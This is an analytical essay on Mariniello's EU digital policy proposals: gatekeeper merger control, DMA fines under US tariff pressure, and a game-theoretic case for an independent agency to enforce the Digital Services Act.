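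*The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, also warns that protectionism would slow the adoption of technology, although ITIF wants closer collaboration with the United States. In *Exit Strategy*, Verdi, Colville and Wierzbicka think the package should go further, and fear that dominant foreign companies could benefit from its current form.

Mariniello's framework makes this dispute harder to settle than his articles suggest. He accepts that strategic autonomy can be part of digital fairness, and cites a study showing that banning Huawei equipment for security reasons made 5G networks much more expensive to build. By that logic, Europe could reasonably pay more for cloud services to be safer. His objection therefore depends on whether favouring European companies makes Europe safer. In February he said that it offers "neither prosperity nor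 security", but a European cloud provider would be harder for the US government to cut off than an American one.

### Acquisitions by gatekeepers

Although Mariniello opposes favouring European companies, he wants much stricter control of the largest platforms, nearly all of them American. In a March 2025 policy brief, *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech*, he writes that the platforms now covered by the Digital Markets Act have bought nearly 700 small companies worldwide since 2000 and notified only 19 attempted acquisitions to the Commission. Bruegel's *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022) counted 1,149 acquisitions by large platforms since 1987, of which the Commission reviewed 21.

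Most of these deals escape control because the EU uses companies' sales to decide which mergers to review. Under the main test, at least two of the companies must each have more than €250 million in sales in the EU. A promising start-up may have millions of users but almost no sales, so a large company can buy it without the Commission's approval to prevent future competition, which economists call a "killer acquisition". The legal scholar Anna Tzanaki describes how the EU and its member states are changing their merger rules in response. The Commission had tried to close the gap by asking national authorities to refer such deals to it, but in 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves.

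Gatekeepers must already tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, but this does not start a review. Mariniello would change the Digital Markets Act so that the Commission could examine any acquisition by a gatekeeper. The Commission currently has to show that a merger would significantly impede competition. He would reverse the burden of proof, so that the gatekeeper had to show that the merger would do no harm. He argues that gatekeepers know more about the market and their own plans than any authority does. A gatekeeper buying a small AI company might, for instance, hand over internal documents about its reasons and show that rivals could get similar technology elsewhere.

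Both arrangements produce mistakes, because the evidence is often unclear. Suppose that in 60 of 100 deals, nobody can prove whether the deal would harm competition, and that 15 of those 60 are harmful and 45 harmless. If the Commission has to prove harm, the 15 harmful deals go through. If the gatekeeper has to prove a deal harmless, the Commission blocks all 60, including the 45 harmless ones. Reversing the burden of proof is then worthwhile only if a harmful deal does more than three times as much damage as the loss of a harmless one. But if gatekeepers responded with new evidence that cleared 30 of the 45, the reversal would be worthwhile whenever a harmful deal did more damage than the loss of a harmless one. The case for Mariniello's proposal therefore depends heavily on how much gatekeepers could actually prove.

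In *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, Nazzini worries that a reversed burden of proof would give authorities open-ended discretion. He also welcomes the British competition authority's decision not to seek powers to block mergers that are unlikely to cause harm but could cause a great deal. A reversed burden could also deter investment in start-ups, since investors often back them in the hope of selling to a large company. Mariniello accepts that mergers can attract venture capital, and he has particular reason to take this concern seriously because he considers access to finance a bigger problem for European technology than regulation.

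The Commission published draft merger guidelines in May 2026. In *The EU’s Merger Guidelines Risk Undermining Their Own Progress*, von Thun and Lavin welcome much of the text but see loopholes for large corporations. The draft's "innovation shield" would make some purchases of start-ups easier to approve. The Open Markets Institute says in *‘Magic Words’ Risk Undermining Significant Progress in Merger Review Guidelines* that the shield should never apply to dominant firms. Like Mariniello, it would make those firms prove that their mergers are harmless.

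Mariniello's proposal depends on who the buyer is, so it would cover Google or Microsoft buying a generative AI start-up. Nvidia's chip business would not bring it under the proposal, because chips are not among the core platform services in the Digital Markets Act. Nvidia's purchase of the AI start-up Run:ai reached the Commission in 2024 only because Italy referred it.

The summary of Mariniello's brief discusses acquisitions but not partnerships, in which a large company might finance an AI developer and supply it with computing power without taking control. A rule limited to full takeovers would be easy to avoid. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) analysed 55 notifications that gatekeepers made between 2023 and 2025 and found that some covered technology licences and "acqui-hires", deals in which the buyer mainly wants a start-up's staff.

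In his February article, Mariniello discusses concentration in AI more broadly and compares the technology to electricity and telecoms, where regulators gave other industries access to essential inputs. He thinks the same approach should apply to AI. This could help a European start-up that needs a dominant company's model or computing power, regardless of how that company gained control of them.

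## Enforcing digital law under political pressure

Stricter rules for gatekeepers will change little if the Commission does not apply them evenly. Mariniello worries about enforcement bias, which means applying a law, for political reasons, more leniently or more harshly than its aims justify. The Commission might treat American companies leniently because it fears US tariffs, or punish them excessively in order to help their European rivals.

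### Fines and the threat of tariffs

In March 2025 the Commission was about to decide whether Apple, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had broken the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The US had threatened tariffs, and Mariniello thought the threat might keep any fines small. In Bruegel's *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU's Digital Markets Act* (2025), he argued that the Commission should impose larger fines if it wanted to limit retaliation.

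Mariniello starts by arguing that a fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose at least as much from it as it gains by breaking the law. If π is the illegal profit, p the probability of a sanction and F the fine, then p × F must be at least π, so F must be at least π / p. If a gatekeeper can earn €1 billion illegally, the fine must be at least €2 billion when the chance of a sanction is 50%, and at least €4 billion when it is 25%. Mariniello compares this to parking, where a small fine is enough on a street that wardens patrol often.

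Mariniello thinks smaller fines would not appease Washington, because President Trump would object to a €300 million fine as much as to a €2 billion one. The Commission could irritate the US less by looking for fewer infringements, since it has wide discretion over inspections and requests for information. But that would lower the chance of catching an infringement, so the remaining fines would have to rise to deter companies as much as before. The same would happen if a national authority that feared Trump stopped helping the Commission gather evidence.

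This conclusion holds only if Washington reacts to the number of fines, not their size. If larger fines brought heavier tariffs, the Commission would have to weigh deterrence against the harm from retaliation. Mariniello also acknowledges that the legal maximum often keeps fines too low to deter companies. If the maximum were €10 billion and the probability of being fined, p, fell below 10%, the expected fine would always be less than the €1 billion of illegal profit.

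On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million (European Commission, *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025). Mariniello's March 2026 brief misdates the decisions to March. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about offers outside its App Store, and Meta had not offered users a service that used less of their personal data. Each fine was around 0.15% of the company's annual sales. A Bruegel newsletter called the fines relatively small but said the Commission might be trying to encourage compliance.

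Google's case took longer. The Commission opened it in March 2024 and fined the company on 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Of the total, €460 million was for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could steer customers to other offers. The next day Trump said the US would investigate the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). This fits Mariniello's view that even a modest fine gives Washington a pretext, although nobody knows how Trump would have reacted to a larger one.

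The Office of the US Trade Representative, USTR (2026), based its case for later tariff proposals on excess manufacturing capacity, so the proposals are not evidence of retaliation for the fines. Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026) reported the proposals in November.

### Too soft or too harsh

In his March 2026 brief for Bruegel, Mariniello gave examples of the Commission yielding to trade threats. It suspended work on an EU digital levy in 2021. In 2024, after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts, it dropped a planned cloud certification scheme's requirements for protecting European data from foreign courts. More recently, the US demanded digital concessions in return for lower steel tariffs, which Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera called blackmail.

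There are also reports of political interference in individual cases. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, recalls media reports that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied to delay an antitrust penalty against Google in 2025 to protect a trade truce. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026), Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a German member of the European Parliament, and Maria Koomen, an independent technology analyst, write that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine over Google Search in early 2026. If their account is right, the pressure delayed the fine but did not prevent it.

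Mariniello has less evidence that enforcement is too harsh. He counted uses of the phrase "protect European" in official Commission documents on digital policy and found that the average rose from four a year in 2000–2019 to 48 a year in 2020–2025. But the phrase could refer to protecting European consumers or children as well as companies, and the Commission had much more digital policy to write about after 2020. He argues more convincingly that terms such as "fairness" in the DMA and "systemic risks" in the Digital Services Act (DSA) are vague enough for a protectionist Commission to exploit.

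Mariniello admits in the brief that there was "no evidence that the Commission has incorrectly enforced" any of the three laws. When he wrote it, the Commission had issued infringement decisions against only Apple, Meta and X, and the courts had not yet reviewed those decisions. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

He adds that bias through inaction is hard to detect, because outsiders rarely know what a regulator chose not to investigate. For example, X sent the Commission a risk assessment in August 2025 that did not mention that people might use its AI model, Grok, to make sexualised images of minors. Such images spread on X the following January. The Commission may have missed a warning sign, but this does not show that it held back for political reasons.

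Küsters, in *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (2026), tried to measure the change using a database of official documents about the DMA. He compared the period from Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to May 2026 with the months before it, going back to March 2024, when gatekeepers had to start complying. After the inauguration, the number of documents per month rose by 18%, but formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. Records of workshops with outside groups fell from twelve to four.

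Those rates imply about 14 formal decisions in each period, although the second period was six months longer. With so few decisions, the difference could easily be due to chance. Küsters acknowledges that the figures do not prove political interference, and that a maturing law or a shortage of staff could also explain them. Zenner and Koomen cite a 76% staffing shortfall in DMA supervision. The Commission also issued its first DMA fines after Trump's return, and Küsters's data end two months before the Google fines.

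The law already sets some limits on political interference. According to Küsters, the Commission may choose which cases to pursue first, but may not drop a confirmed violation to protect trade relations. A court could annul a decision made for that reason, but only with strong evidence of the motive. Cutting back investigations to please Washington, the option Mariniello considered in his article on fines, might therefore be unlawful as well as unwise.

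### A game between Brussels and Washington

Mariniello's case for an agency rests partly on a simple game in the 2026 brief. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. He uses letters for the payoffs, but as an illustration, the EU might gain 2 and the US lose 1 from enforcement, while in a trade war the EU would lose 3 and the US 2.

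| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −1, US −3 | EU 2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −3, US −2 | EU 0, US 0 |

In ordinary play, the EU does better by enforcing, regardless of what the US does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the US imposes no tariffs, and −1 instead of −3 if the US imposes them. The US does better without tariffs, whether or not the EU enforces. So the EU enforces, and the US imposes no tariffs and accepts a loss of 1.

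A credible threat changes the EU's choice. If the US is certain to impose tariffs whenever the EU enforces, and only then, the EU gets −1 from enforcing and 0 from not enforcing, so it stops enforcing. The US then avoids its loss of 1 without the losses of a trade war, because it does not need to carry out the threat.

If an independent agency enforces the rules and the Commission cannot stop it, tariffs can no longer secure softer enforcement. The US can accept a loss of 1, or retaliate and lose 3. If it cares only about these payoffs, it drops the threat, and the EU again gets 2. In Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), Mariniello called this strategy "burning the bridge", because the Commission gains credibility by giving up its ability to retreat.

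The weakness is that the threat worked only because the EU believed the US would harm itself to carry it out. If the US still carries out the threat after the EU creates an agency, the EU gets −1 instead of the 0 it would have got by giving in. Mariniello expects the US to give up in the long run, since retaliation would achieve nothing. But he also cites the 2025 US tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico as a self-defeating measure.

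With these numbers, delegation is better than giving in if the chance of retaliation is below two in three. That threshold is the EU's gain from enforcement divided by its loss from a trade war, so it falls as the loss grows. If the loss were 20 instead of 3, delegation would be better only when the chance of retaliation was below one in ten.

Mariniello does not expect an agency to stop the threats themselves. In January 2026 the US threatened Britain after Ofcom, its communications regulator, began investigating X, even though the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations. The US could also put pressure on the agency's staff. In December 2025 it imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner.

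The US could also try to change the laws themselves, for example through a deal to weaken the DMA. An agency could not prevent this, because the Commission would still propose legislation, and Parliament and national governments would still vote on it. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying in April that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". The paper also sets out how the US could retaliate under Section 301 of its Trade Act if those talks fail.

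### Why Mariniello narrowed the proposal

In September 2025 Mariniello wanted an independent authority to take over the Commission's digital enforcement in general. He already recognised that a separate agency might be less accountable and have less influence on new laws, but he thought political pressure was the bigger problem. In March 2026 he recommended an agency only for the DSA. Bruegel's *How can a political European Commission be an effective digital watchdog?* (2026), a newsletter published three days before the brief, gives the main reasons: there are legal obstacles to moving enforcement of the other two laws, and the Commission would lose expertise it needs to draft legislation.

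The concern about expertise goes back to *Competition Agency Design in Globalized Markets*, a 2016 paper by Mariniello and William Kovacic, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. They discussed the conflict between an agency's independence and its accountability, and warned that a separate agency can lose its say over legislation, which may affect markets more than any case the agency brings. Officials who have investigated companies know which rules are easy to evade, which helps them draft better ones.

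The legal obstacle is the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment of what is now the EU Court of Justice. The doctrine allows EU institutions to delegate clearly defined technical tasks to an outside agency, but not broad discretion that amounts to making policy. In 2014 the court relaxed this limit when it upheld the powers of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) over short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The court accepted that an agency may have some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and courts can review its decisions. In 2024 the EU created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which will supervise some financial groups directly and can fine them.

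Mariniello applies these considerations to each law:

- **The DMA** grew out of the Commission's antitrust cases, and its competition and digital departments enforce it together. A separate agency would lose the benefits of that cooperation and might pursue a company for conduct that the competition department was already investigating, although EU law forbids punishing the same offence twice. The DMA is also the most exposed to a Meroni challenge, because its enforcement powers resemble the competition powers that the EU Treaty gives the Commission itself.
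- **The AI Act** has fewer problems with Meroni, because much of the enforcer's work is checking whether products comply with set requirements. But the rules are still changing, as the Digital Omnibus shows, and Mariniello thinks the Commission needs to keep the AI Office's expertise while this continues. He leaves open the possibility of an agency later, and the Act itself requires a review of the question by August 2029.
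- **The DSA** faces the most political pressure, because it affects online speech. In 2025 a US congressional committee published a report calling it a censorship threat, and in January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the national law implementing it. Mariniello expects its text to stay stable, while Commission guidelines on matters such as elections and the protection of children increasingly define what platforms must do.

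However, the DSA is a difficult case under Meroni because, even with guidelines, deciding whether a platform has done enough about election disinformation requires political as well as technical judgement. Mariniello's proposal would also leave the DMA with the Commission. DMA fines provoked Trump's announcement in July 2026, so an agency limited to the DSA would not have protected the Commission in that dispute.

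Giving different laws to different enforcers creates another difficulty when one product comes under several of them. Euronews has since reported that the EU placed ChatGPT under its strictest digital safety rules. Under Mariniello's proposal, OpenAI would answer to the new agency on DSA compliance and to the Commission on its AI models.

### The proposed agency

The DSA agency would supervise very large platforms and search engines directly. It could demand information, inspect and audit companies, open investigations, decide whether a company had broken the law, and impose fines and remedies. The Commission could still decide which platforms the agency supervises and set the broad principles for judging how they reduce risks. Companies could appeal to the EU courts.

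Mariniello would protect the agency's independence with features of ESMA and AMLA. Its leaders would serve fixed terms and could lose their posts only for serious misconduct or an inability to do the job. Fees from supervised companies can make it harder to put political pressure on such an agency through its budget. The Commission already charges large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income under the DSA.

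These details matter because formal independence may achieve little on its own. The brief cites a study of competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, which found that formally independent authorities had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Other research found that this benefit disappears if governments keep control in practice. Mariniello concludes that delegation would "greatly improve" digital enforcement, but this evidence doesn't support such a strong claim, especially since he calls the empirical evidence limited.

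He estimates that the agency would need 200 to 250 staff. AMLA expects to employ slightly more than 400 people and to supervise 40 financial groups, or about ten employees per group. At the same ratio, the 21 very large platforms and search engines in his calculation would need about 210. Many of the staff could come from the Commission's DSA unit and its centre for research on algorithms, and national authorities could lend others.

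Setting up the agency would probably take three to four years. Even if legislators amended the DSA in 2027 and work began at once, the agency would not be ready until 2030 or 2031, after Trump's term ends in January 2029. It could protect the EU against future pressure, but the Commission would have to deal with the present dispute itself. Mariniello suggests transforming the existing board of national DSA regulators might be quicker. But the Commission chairs that board, so the board would need a radically different structure to become independent.

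### A broader alternative

Zenner and Koomen want an agency that also covers the DMA, general-purpose AI models, and some cross-border cases under data laws. They would begin with a forum where regulators coordinate their work. The EU would then convert the European Health and Digital Executive Agency into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. In the long run, they want Treaty changes to allow fully independent agencies across the digital economy.

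They estimate that their agency would need 450 to 500 staff, including about 350 from the Commission's present and planned enforcement teams. The Commission would still decide which companies and models the agency supervises. Their plan would group staff by problem, with one team for gatekeepers' conduct and another for AI models and data, for example. This would suit a product such as ChatGPT better than Mariniello's division by law.

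They reply to Mariniello's point that the DMA and the AI Act are not yet stable enough. They argue that by 2028 the relevant parts of the AI Act will have applied for two years and DMA enforcement will be more settled. This is a reasonable answer on timing, but legislators could easily amend the AI Act again as the technology changes. It also does not address his concern about separating the DMA from competition enforcement, which will remain however settled the law becomes. They have a partial answer on lost expertise, because the Commission would keep its policy staff.

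Converting an existing agency may save less effort than they suggest. The agency cannot enforce laws against companies in its present form, so legislators would have to pass a new founding act and amend each law it was to enforce. Bertuzzi notes that national governments have resisted giving up regulatory powers or paying for a costly new body.

CERRE's *EU Regulation and Institutions for Digital Competitiveness* (2025) proposes a smaller change, which is to create separate teams inside the Commission for legislation, enforcement, evaluation and industrial strategy. This would keep expertise in the same institution and could start much sooner. But if the commissioners responsible for trade and foreign policy took part in the final decision on a fine, Washington would still have a reason to threaten them. CERRE also suggests going further by splitting the Commission into separate bodies, one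 of which would enforce the rules impartially.
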